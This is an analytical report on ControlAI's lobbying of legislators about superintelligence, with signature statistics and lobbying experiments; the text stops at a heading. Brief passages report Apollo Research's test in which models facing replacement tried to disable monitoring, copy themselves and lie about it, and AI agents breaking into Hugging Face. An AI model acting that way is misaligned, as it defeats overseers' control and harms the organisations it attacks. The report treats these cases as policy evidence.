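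García Martínez had no contacts in Parliament. She first approached members with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people, and then began emailing others cold. Her email offers a 45-minute explanation that the legislator's own office has no time to prepare. Legislators can attend themselves or send a staff member. Most failed approaches get no reply, which she attributes to full inboxes, so she keeps writing. She reports that nobody has been angry and that some people have thanked her. But people annoyed by a fifth email would probably delete it without telling her.

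By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, and the parliamentarian was present at all but 14 of them. MPs made up 42% of the sample and peers 35%. The remaining 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and could lend their names to the campaign but could not vote on a bill at Westminster.

Two people from ControlAI usually attend, and García Martínez suggests that one focus on warmth and the other on clarity. They prepare by reading what the member has said in Hansard, the official record of debates. About 80% of the pitch stays the same between meetings, and they use the rest to try out new arguments, preferably on staff, who are franker than their employers. British parliamentarians seldom tell visitors that a meeting wasted their time, so ControlAI discounts compliments and looks for actions, such as a signature or an offer to sponsor an event.

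Campaigners usually ask legislators to sign a four-sentence statement. The first sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The second says that specialised AIs, such as those used in medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services". The third makes the boldest claim: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The fourth urges the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

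More than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement by February 2026, although staff and MPs who saw it early on had told ControlAI that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". The careful wording probably helped. The statement does not mention a ban, and a legislator can sign it without personally predicting extinction because its first sentence only reports what experts have said. The promise it refers to comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the party to keep it.

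The request fails when a legislator cannot see what signing would achieve. One stopped García Martínez halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical next steps earlier. She also ends meetings by asking which colleagues might be interested. An introduction takes the legislator very little effort, but the campaign had no supporters to make introductions at first, and the first signatures were the hardest to get. Later signatories could see that Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, had already signed.

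A supporter can then go public without anyone's permission, by writing an article, asking a minister a question or applying for a debate. In December 2025 several MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles. The House of Lords debated the threat from superintelligence twice in January 2026, once specifically on an international moratorium. ControlAI advises members on debates like these. A minister can, however, answer every question in such a debate without committing the government to anything.

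The last step is to put legal text before Parliament. According to lgonza, Sobel drafted the shutdown amendment, NC12, with ControlAI's input. Its 11 co-sponsors included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative. Both had signed the statement, though they agree on little else. The amendment and the bill then needed the government's support, which campaigners cannot secure by briefing backbenchers.

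### The pitch

García Martínez starts with the 2023 extinction statement and hands the legislator the list of signatories. The legislator reads the names, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is on the list. García Martínez then says that the names surprised her too and that she wondered what was worrying these people, and by then the legislator wants to know as well. If she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the legislator would ask how, and she would have to defend the claim on her own authority, which she considers too slight.

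She explains this by saying that AI is "grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand how it works. To make a language model, developers set up a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, feed it text, and use an algorithm to change the numbers so that the network's predictions improve. Nobody writes instructions for how the finished model should translate a sentence or hide a mistake, and inspecting the network reveals little about why it does either. She quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that his field understands perhaps 3% of how these systems work. "Grown" slightly understates the role of the developers, who choose the training data and reward the behaviour they want.

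She has used a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, as evidence that models misbehave. The researchers gave models a goal and left documents for them to find, some of which revealed that the developers planned to replace the model. Some models tried to switch off their monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere, and then lied about it. Legislators ought to hear, along with this result, that in most of the tests the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The Hugging Face incident is a better example for campaigners because it caused real damage.

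The pitch then turns to what Parliament should do, with an argument that García Martínez sets out formally:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore AI should have to meet strict safety standards.

She illustrates the point with three examples: a bridge must bear several times its expected load, a medicine must pass trials in several phases, and an aircraft must be certified before it carries passengers. Casar made a similar point in the United States when he called advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck", Common Dreams reported.

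The weak premise is that AI is comparable to other high-risk technologies. Bridges, medicines and aircraft count as high-risk because they have killed people in well-understood ways, and governments wrote many of the rules after those deaths. In 1938, Congress began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe, a year after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 Americans. Superintelligence has no such record. Campaigners can fairly reply that nobody should wait for an extinction before acting, but then their case depends on their forecast, and the comparison with bridges adds little.

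Engineers can also calculate the loads a bridge must withstand, but no one has an equivalent figure for AI. Medicines are a closer match, since regulators approve some drugs on the basis of trials even though nobody fully understands how they work. But patients in a trial resemble those who will later take the drug, whereas a model much more capable than those already tested might behave quite differently, and might detect that it is being tested.

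The comparison with drugs, aircraft and bridges supports licensing AI before release, so a legislator could accept the whole argument without agreeing to a ban on development. Drug companies can invent compounds freely but need permission to give them to people, and manufacturers fly prototypes before an aircraft is certified. To argue for a ban on development, campaigners need a comparison with work that can do serious harm while it is still in the laboratory, such as research on dangerous viruses.

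García Martínez brings polls, including one that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov, and a selection of press cuttings to show that voters care. Legislators often ask to keep the cuttings. This makes sense, because anyone who signs will have to explain why to colleagues and constituents, and will need a better reason than a persuasive pitch from people they liked.

### What legislators say against it

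Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investment. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. This is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere experts can still be mistaken, and others in the field think these ones are. The Labour MP Darren Jones argued in an open letter, described in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. His reason was that either the danger is serious or companies are frightening the public for money.

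Others are too unimpressed by the technology to fear it. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She responds with examples of alarming AI behaviour, though she jokes that a robot doing a backflip would persuade people faster than any pitch. This objection has become harder to hold since early 2025, because AI agents have since broken into several companies.

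One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm perfectly. That question is a little unfair, since no regulator is perfect either. A stronger reply is that directors answer mainly to the company, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside it. OpenAI's board was supposed to be an exception, with a duty to humanity written into the company's structure, but when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days.

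Defeatists point to social media, and one asked how governments could manage something as powerful as AI if they cannot get videos of suicides taken off the internet. García Martínez replies that no one can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. This explains why early action is better than late action, but it does not show that a government that struggles to police videos could police AI research, and the defeatist has good reason to press the point.

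She also meets people who assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, when it only needs to work out, correctly, that deceiving them would serve its goal. China comes up constantly in the American debate but is not on her list of common challenges, perhaps because British legislators worry less about losing a race that their country is not leading.

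### Asking for a ban or asking for less

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out the group's strategy of the same name. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and persuade them to take a position on those policies. Volunteers abroad can follow the same plan. ControlAI's *How to Help* gives them a template email and tells them to demand that their government put the policies into law.

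The main reason for being so direct, according to Miotti (2026), is that governments will stop superintelligence only if they really understand the danger, because stopping it would take money, diplomatic leverage and years of attention. A legislator who supports a transparency rule because it sounds sensible has not accepted any of that, so the campaigner would have to start again when asking for a ban. García Martínez adds that advocates who soften the message for one party will be caught, and lose trust, when members compare notes. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* is harsher about other groups' plans, which it accuses of tackling parts of the problem "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically".

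Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar case in 2025, urging people who fear AI to say so plainly and without embarrassment. He argued that listeners take a danger less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed to mention it.

Advocates of smaller steps can point to existing legislation. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener returned with a narrower bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Congress is considering similar proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a bill that would require large developers to keep the government informed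 about their most advanced models and plan against severe cyber harms, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Judging by the headline, the compromise would also weaken state laws.

Some people who favor gradual approaches are as frightened as Miotti. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen want to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, and to force the companies to be more open. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane has also called for "meaningful action over policy perfection", but his company would be subject to whatever Congress passes and has an obvious interest in modest rules.

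Forecasts can damage campaigners' credibility because legislators remember them. If a campaigner warns of superintelligence within five years and it does not arrive, legislators' staff may stop returning calls, even about reporting rules they would once have supported. A demand with no chance of passing also uses up an ally's time and goodwill. Steinhauser's reservations about the Sanders bill show an ally holding back.

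Campaigners sometimes hope that a radical demand will make a moderate one look reasonable. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In experiments on climate and animal-rights campaigns, the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 that a radical faction could raise public support for a moderate one. The effect came from the radicals' tactics, such as damaging property, rather than their demands. ControlAI makes radical demands but uses conventional tactics, so the effect may not apply to it.

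ControlAI mixes the two approaches. It is blunt about the danger, but it first asked British legislators to sign a call for regulation that the government had already promised. García Martínez writes that the conversation moved to prohibition as legislators came to understand the issue. She also advises campaigners to compromise on details and hold firm only on the parts the policy depends on. In Washington, the group supports the much narrower AI Kill Switch Act, as a list from Rep. Lieu's office shows.

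This gradual escalation could also damage trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has accused ControlAI's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation" over existential risk. Miotti replied with a list of articles and testimony going back to 2023 in which the leaders spoke openly about extinction, and asked for specific examples. The list shows that they have not hidden their fears, but a legislator who signed the statement might still be surprised to see the campaign use the same coalition to promote a ban.

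On this record, campaigners lose little by mentioning extinction in a private meeting. Demanding a ban hurts them more, because it alienates allies who want a law soon, and narrower bills have so far become law more often. But none of those laws would stop a company from building superintelligence, so Miotti has no reason to see them as progress towards his goal.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, proposes that lobbyists help sympathetic legislators do more about an issue they already care about by supplying labour, information and drafting. Legislators need this help because they care about many more issues than they have time for. This account differs from the usual picture of lobbying as either buying votes or changing minds.

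Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, in which a donor adds to whatever the recipient spends. In simplified form, if a legislator puts *a* hours into an issue and lobbyists add *m* hours for each of them, then

total work on the issue = a × (1 + m)

Suppose a bill takes 300 hours to prepare and an MP can spare only 10. A campaign can get the bill ready by supplying 29 hours for each of the MP's. But if the MP does not care about the bill and spends no time on it, the total is zero however many hours the campaign offers for each of the MP's. That is why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them and don't need persuading.

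ControlAI's work on the UK bill fits this account closely. The group wrote the draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and announced that supporters of its campaign would soon introduce it. Its website still invites any parliamentarian who wants to "table our bill" to get in touch. Ministers have a professional office to draft their bills, while a backbencher has only a handful of staff, who also have other work. Sobel was already a supporter, so he needed a draft more than persuasion.

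ControlAI's first briefings fit Hall and Deardorff's account less well, because they go to legislators with no settled view. Hall and Deardorff would expect a lobbyist to have better uses for that time. The briefings would fit their account if ControlAI mainly finds legislators this way who were already uneasy about AI and had never had help acting on it.

The American bill shows the limits of a subsidy, since its sponsors were free to take as much of the help as they liked. ControlAI advised on the bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report. The group had also written its own draft, which Miotti says he shared with offices in both parties. That draft would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar added the pause and the new department, so opponents can more easily describe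 their bill as an attack on AI in general.

### Washington and Ottawa

ControlAI took the method abroad in 2025, with far fewer people than in London. lgonza gives these figures for early May 2026, and they come largely from the campaign itself.

| | London | Ottawa | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff briefing legislators | About 3 | 1 | About 1.2 full-time equivalents |
| Period | 16 months | About 9 months | About 9 months |
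| Reach | More than 160 meetings | 100 legislators | 18 members of Congress; staff at more than 90 offices |
| Main visible result | Signed statement, Lords debates, NC12 | Committee hearings | Meetings, with no comparable statement |

The main difference between London and Washington is that García Martínez nearly always met the parliamentarian in London, while ControlAI has mostly met staff in Washington. A member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom specialise in policy, and a campaigner usually has to convince one of them first. The staff member then gives the member of Congress a shorter version of the argument, without the campaigner present. This makes the advice about memorable phrases even more important, and the campaigner can't be sure what the member heard.

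Connor Leahy, who moved to Washington to lead ControlAI's American work, has to keep it acceptable to both parties. ControlAI describes the operation as strictly non-partisan and does not support moratoriums on building data centres, a cause Senator Sanders took up in December 2025. Sanders gave the group its greatest American success, but he also ties the issue to those moratoriums and to one side of politics.

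Volunteers also lobby Congress, often with borrowed methods. Torres, in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, offers a four-page document to leave behind after a meeting. It covers who is warning about AI, then AI's growing abilities and misbehaviour, and then policy, roughly the order García Martínez uses. Torres's *Cheat Sheet* also passes on García Martínez's advice to accept a coffee if offered. PauseAI's volunteers asked for a treaty with China to halt the most advanced AI, and also for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill to make developers submit their most powerful systems for government testing. Their meetings seemed to go fairly well but were hard to judge, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026).

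In Ottawa the campaign has worked mainly through committees, which choose many of their own subjects and can summon witnesses without waiting for a government bill. Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour testified to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti followed in March 2026. Leahy appeared before a Senate committee that April. Witnesses from MIRI and FLI also testified during the hearings. For a campaign with one employee in the country, testifying was an efficient way to get extinction risk onto the parliamentary record. But committees can only make recommendations, and the Canadian government can decline them, as the British government declined NC12.

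## Whether briefings change legislators' positions

A briefing could get a legislator's attention, change what they believe about AI, prompt them to make a public statement, lead them to sponsor a bill or amendment, or win their vote. Campaigners mostly count public statements, because signatures are easy to add up. ControlAI's figures also cover attention and, for a few legislators, sponsorship, but not votes.

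Legislators' beliefs are the hardest to observe. García Martínez treats a public stance as a verifiable sign that a legislator understands the issue and cares about it. It is a rough indicator, because a backbencher can sign a statement as a favour to a colleague, while a convinced minister can't sign without breaking with government policy. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point where it could start to do significant harm, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His government had refused to support the ban less than three months earlier, and a count of signatures would class him as unpersuaded.

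### What ControlAI reports

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and she reported that 1 in 3 of those she met had signed the campaign's statement. On 5 May 2026, lgonza reported 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings, and said that about 48.5% of the briefed legislators who were not already supporters had signed. All of these figures come from the campaign or people close to it.

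A good many parliamentarians were willing to sign without first hearing the 45-minute explanation. The 48.5% signing rate excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting started, so it is lower than the 78% found by dividing all 125 signatures by the 160 meetings. Even if every meeting had been a first briefing of someone who was not yet a supporter, a 48.5% rate would account for only about 78 signatures. Roughly 45 of the 125 must have signed some other way, and probably more, since some of the meetings were follow-ups. lgonza attributes between five and ten signatures to emails from constituents. The rest presumably came through colleagues or from ControlAI simply sending the statement.

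The rise from 1 in 3 to nearly 1 in 2 may mean the campaign became more effective, but the two rates may not be comparable. If they are, with about 23 signatures from the first 70 briefings and about 73 from the first 150, more than 60% of the later 80 briefings produced signatures. But the earlier rate covers everyone García Martínez met, while the later one excludes existing supporters. Legislators also take time to decide, so someone briefed in April 2025 who signed in September would count as a failure in the first figure and a success in the second.

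García Martínez also says support grew faster over time. She says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, the next 30 to 40 came steadily, and after 40 to 50 the campaign began to grow on its own as supporters introduced their colleagues. The published counts allow a rough check of this account.

| Date | Signatories | Average gain per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
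| Mid-May 2025 | About 25, from the 1-in-3 rate | About 4, counting from November 2024 |
| 9 December 2025 | More than 100 | About 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 |
| 30 July 2026 | "More than 125" | Little or none |

*UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (TechRepublic, 2025) gives the December count, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the July one. Growth sped up in the second half of 2025 by about as much as García Martínez reports. It then roughly halved, and was already slowing when she wrote in February 2026 that the message was "spreading faster and faster". The campaign may have run out of easy recruits or moved its effort to the ban. The July figure may also come from a slogan that nobody had updated.

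Even the faster growth in 2025 has several possible explanations, each of which would produce the same curve. Legislators may have copied each other, as García Martínez believes. But constituents' use of ControlAI's email tool also grew rapidly in the second half of that year, and press coverage was increasing.

The campaign's results abroad are harder to measure, because neither the Ottawa nor the Washington operation has reported a conversion rate. ControlAI's one employee in Ottawa met legislators about as fast as three people did in London. The Canadian hearings show that legislators paid attention, and ControlAI's advice on the Sanders bill shows that it can help a willing sponsor. But the published figures do not show how many of the 100 Canadian legislators, 18 members of Congress and congressional staff it met changed their views. ControlAI also advertises "over 200 parliamentarians"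 briefed beside its "110+ UK lawmakers" signed up, which suggests a rate of 55%. But the 200 probably includes people abroad whom nobody had asked to sign the British statement, since García Martínez had given only 140 first briefings in the UK by February 2026.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatories in 16 months is a lot, and concluded that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group. The assessment's two writers declare their ties to ControlAI. They let it comment on their draft and recommended that donors give it more money.

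Two of the eight comparisons are barely relevant to recruiting parliamentarians, because Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from 223,737 voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors. Others involve a different kind of commitment. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts at least 375 parliamentarians over 40 years, but they joined all-party groups, which meet to discuss a subject and ask nothing of their members. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a caucus of MPs from one party, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a faction of MPs.

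Three campaigns are closer matches. Zero Hour seeks support for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaigned from 2005 for a climate law. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs, so a fair comparison of speed has to leave out the peers and devolved members among ControlAI's signatories. Its 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs.

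| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | About 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI ties for last on this measure. The 16-month figure is also favorable to ControlAI, because García Martínez dates her first briefings to September 2024, three months before lgonza's start date.

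The MPs who backed The Big Ask did something easier by signing a Commons motion that had no legal force. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, polls showing 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target, and has more than 75,000 registered supporters. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI has kept pace with Zero Hour from that starting point, which is an achievement, though a more modest one than lgonza claims.

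lgonza also says that ControlAI has reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That would mean there were about 1,400 of them. The House of Commons has 650 members and the House of Lords roughly 800, which already makes more than 1,400. The Scottish Parliament has 129 members and the Northern Ireland Assembly 90, and the Welsh Senedd had 60 until it expanded after the election of May 2026. With those included, the total was about 1,730 and ControlAI's share was about 7%. lgonza seems to have counted the devolved signatories without counting the legislatures they sit in. Separating them is more informative. ControlAI had signed up about 6% of the members at Westminster, who could vote on its bill, and more than 11% of the devolved members, who could not.

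A campaign can recruit people quickly either by changing their minds or by finding those who already agree, so recruitment speed also does not measure persuasion. The Big Ask ended with an Act of Parliament in 2008, so it at least reached the last of the five outcomes.

### When the request gets harder

The campaign's first statement asked for binding regulation, which Labour had already promised. A letter on 11 September 2026 made the much harder request that Burnham support Sobel's ban on superintelligence and pursue an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the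 Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

Comparing 70 with 125 exaggerates the fall, because 32 of the 125 sat in devolved legislatures and the letter came from MPs and peers. The letter had about three-quarters as many names as the 93 at Westminster, which is a small drop for such a large change in the request. But the two lists may not contain the same people. The total could be the same even if half of the original signatories had refused and newcomers had replaced some of them. Many of the best-known signatories also risked little by signing, since former ministers no longer have a government job to protect and peers do not face voters.

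The fall is steeper for sponsorship. Sobel and 11 other MPs sponsored NC12, the emergency shutdown amendment, in March 2026, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement by May. But an amendment needs only one sponsor, and campaigners usually stop collecting names once they have a good range of parties. The number of sponsors on the bill for the ban itself is an even less useful measure of support, because Commons rules allow no more than 12 names on a bill. Sobel also introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The Commons often allows such bills to be introduced without a vote, so the bill's introduction is not evidence that a majority supported it.

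A legislator who does act may have agreed all along. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Hunt opened his January 2026 debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support. The campaign plainly helped him, but his thanks do not establish whether it changed his mind.

### How a 48% conversion rate can hide a small effect

The main problem with the conversion rate is that legislators who accept a meeting differ from those who don't. An example with invented numbers shows how much this selection effect can distort the rate.

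Suppose a campaign invites 400 legislators to a briefing, and 100 accept. Forty of them are already uneasy about AI and would sign the statement if somebody emailed it to them. Nobody has, so the campaign does not count them as existing supporters. The other 60 have no settled view, and the briefing persuades 8 of them. The campaign truthfully reports that 48% of attendees converted, although the briefing changed the decisions of only 8 of the 100.

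Comparing them with the legislators who turned the meeting down makes matters worse. Suppose the campaign emails the statement to those 300 and 6 of them sign, which is 2%. The gap between the two groups is then 46 percentage points, made up like this:

48 − 2 = 8 + (40 − 2)

The briefing's effect is 8 points. The other 38 points are the selection effect, the difference in willingness that existed before any meetings. The same 48% would also be consistent with a large effect. If only 10 of the 100 had been ready to sign, the briefing would have persuaded 38. The conversion rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it does not show what the same people would have done without the briefing.

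ControlAI's rule of excluding existing supporters does not solve this, because it does not exclude legislators who would have declared their support as soon as anyone asked.

It is unknown how much the briefings added to simply asking legislators to sign. Most of the people García Martínez briefed knew little about AI, and early readers of the statement told her that nobody would sign it, which suggests that few were ready to sign at the outset. But dozens signed without a counted meeting, and the request was mild. The campaign as a whole did produce the signatures, since without it there would have been no statement to sign.

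### The summer of 2026

A second problem is that the letter and the bill both came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so a legislator who backed a ban in September might have been responding to a briefing, the news, or both. Supporters pointed to the news. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that she could not believe how far she had to scroll to find reports of the attack. Sobel cited OpenAI when he argued for a ban in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

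ControlAI's own chief executive, Miotti, gives much of the credit to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, in September. Coxon warned that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti wrote that this warning had caused lawmakers around the world to wake up to the threat. If he is right, it persuaded some lawmakers within a week, after two years of briefings had not. Before the summer, García Martínez had already listed other outside influences, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

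A defender of briefings could argue that news has little effect unless someone is ready to act on it. On this view, Sobel could introduce a bill within two months of the attack because ControlAI had a draft and he knew whom to ask for support. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that lobbying helps legislators who are already willing to act. Briefings would then matter only when something goes wrong, and their effect would be very hard to detect by counting signatures after meetings.

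Burnham's own shift is also hard to attribute to campaigners. The letter asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence. On 30 November he said that controlling AI would be the main goal of that presidency, and that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. But the Associated Press reported that Burnham attributed his concern to the government's AI Security Institute, which believes, but is not certain, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, before Burnham took over. Burnham also promised human control of AI, which is much less than a ban.

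### Briefings assigned by lottery

A field experiment can deal with both problems by randomly assigning real legislators to receive a briefing or not, so that the two groups are alike on average and read the same news. Zelizer ran one in an American state legislature for *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). He did not name the state, but later said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that it was in the South.

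*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), the doctoral dissertation behind the article, describes how the study worked. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in military veterans, met legislators one at a time. The study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, or 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. For each legislator, a lottery picked four bills for the staff member to explain, and the other 12 served as that legislator's comparison.

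The deliberately dry briefings set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost on one page, and the caucus did not endorse any of the bills. Zelizer then counted cosponsorships, in which a legislator adds their name to a colleague's bill.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that were explained to them and 8.1% of those that weren't, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10). The published article describes this as a 60% increase, which is correct but makes the effect sound bigger than it was. Across 304 explanations of bills, the difference amounts to about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings.

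The briefings on one bill pointed out a serious drafting error and reduced the bill's support. Legislators who had heard about the error were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer warns against making too much of one bill picked out after the fact. But the bill was also by far the most popular of the 16, and it lowers the average effect. Without it, his figures imply that the briefings raised cosponsorship from about 4% to about 10%.

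The briefings mainly affected legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills, and made little difference to those who rarely did. Explaining a bill therefore widened the gap between its likely supporters and everyone else. Zelizer also checked whether the briefings had merely told legislators that a bill existed. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which every legislator would have heard of, so legislators probably learned something from the content of the briefings.

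This experiment resembles the AI campaign in several ways. Veterans' bills rarely divide the parties, and no committee specialised in them. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented a veterans' group, so legislators were as short of information about veterans' issues as British MPs are about AI. The legislature was also part-time, with few staff.

The differences probably matter more. In Zelizer's study, the person giving the briefing worked for a group of the legislators' own colleagues and had no position to promote, whereas ControlAI wants legislators' signatures. Cosponsoring a scholarship for cadets carries no risk, while backing a ban on superintelligence means opposing the government and some very rich companies. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue. All 76 legislators he approached agreed to meet, so his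 result applies to nearly a whole chamber. Many of García Martínez's approaches got no reply, so her result applies only to people who wanted to meet.

Nobody in the experiment heard anything frightening. The closest thing was the bad news about the flawed bill, which made legislators more cautious. Such caution could help a campaign against superintelligence, since its message is a warning. It could also hurt, because the cautious response to a strange request is usually not to act on it.

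### Whether legislators copy each other

García Martínez's claim that support spreads from one parliamentarian to the next is plausible and has some experimental support. Political scientists call this cue-taking. A legislator who doesn't have time to study a bill follows the lead of a better-informed colleague. In surveys, legislators have attributed between 40% and 75% of their votes to cue-taking.

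Stricter tests had found much less influence between legislators. One used the random assignment of offices in Congress to see whether neighbours influenced each other, and found no substantial effect. Zelizer tested for such influence by combining the briefing experiment with a second one in the same legislature. He looked at legislators who had not been briefed on a bill but worked closely with someone who had. Since a lottery had decided who got the briefing, any change among these colleagues must have come from the contact.

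The unbriefed colleagues changed their positions. Zelizer reports that cues determined a far larger share of positions than earlier studies had suggested, and that legislators who got both a briefing and a cue became more supportive than the two effects added together would predict. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, concludes that changing one legislator's mind can change others' minds too.

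This is the most encouraging of the experiments for campaigners, because it means that counting only the people they met would understate a briefing's effect. It also supports ControlAI's practice of asking for introductions. But it does not show that growth accelerates after 40 or 50 supporters. Copying between close colleagues can die out after one step if each supporter brings in fewer than one other on average. The slowdown in signatures during 2026 fits that pattern better than it fits self-sustaining growth.

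Copying can also work against a campaign, because most MPs take their strongest cues from their party's leaders and whips. From September 2026, the government opposed the ban.

### Lobbyists, emails and mayors

Other experiments more closely resemble parts of ControlAI's work. *The Limits of Lobbying*, a later paper by Zelizer, Camp and Schwam-Baird, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures. This time the lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' positions.

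That discouraging result is more relevant to campaigners than the encouraging 2018 one, because ControlAI is an outside group with a cause, not part of the legislature's staff. The results may differ because legislators discount what they hear from people who want something, or because most have already made up their minds about a bill by the time a lobbyist approaches them. The second explanation applies less to superintelligence, which many MPs had never considered. A study can also find no detectable effect because it is too small to pick up a modest one, so the result doesn't show that lobbying has no effect.

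Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested messages about AI itself. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, varying the content at random, and tracked whether the legislators followed links to further material. Stories and expert information drew about equal interest, and both drew more than a plain message. The result for stories fits García Martínez's advice to give legislators something they can remember and repeat. The study is large and its subject is close to this report's, but it measured only attention, the first of the five outcomes, and a legislator can open a link without committing to a position.

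The strongest evidence that information can change what governments do comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs after hearing them. In the second, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

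The Brazilian study is unusual because it measured both belief and action, but the action was easy. A mayor can order reminder letters without anyone's permission, the letters cost almost nothing, and a town that sends them soon sees the money come in. A backbench MP cannot enact a ban on superintelligence, which would be costly, and if the ban worked nobody would see the catastrophe it had prevented. The mayors also heard the results of completed trials, while MPs hear forecasts on which experts disagree. The finding about belief probably applies to MPs better than the finding about policy does.

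These experiments make it likely that a good briefing has some effect on legislators who are already inclined to agree, but far less than 48 points. Zelizer's 5 points is a better starting guess for how much the explanation itself increases signatures, though the effect could easily be larger or smaller for a subject this unfamiliar.

### A study that would settle it

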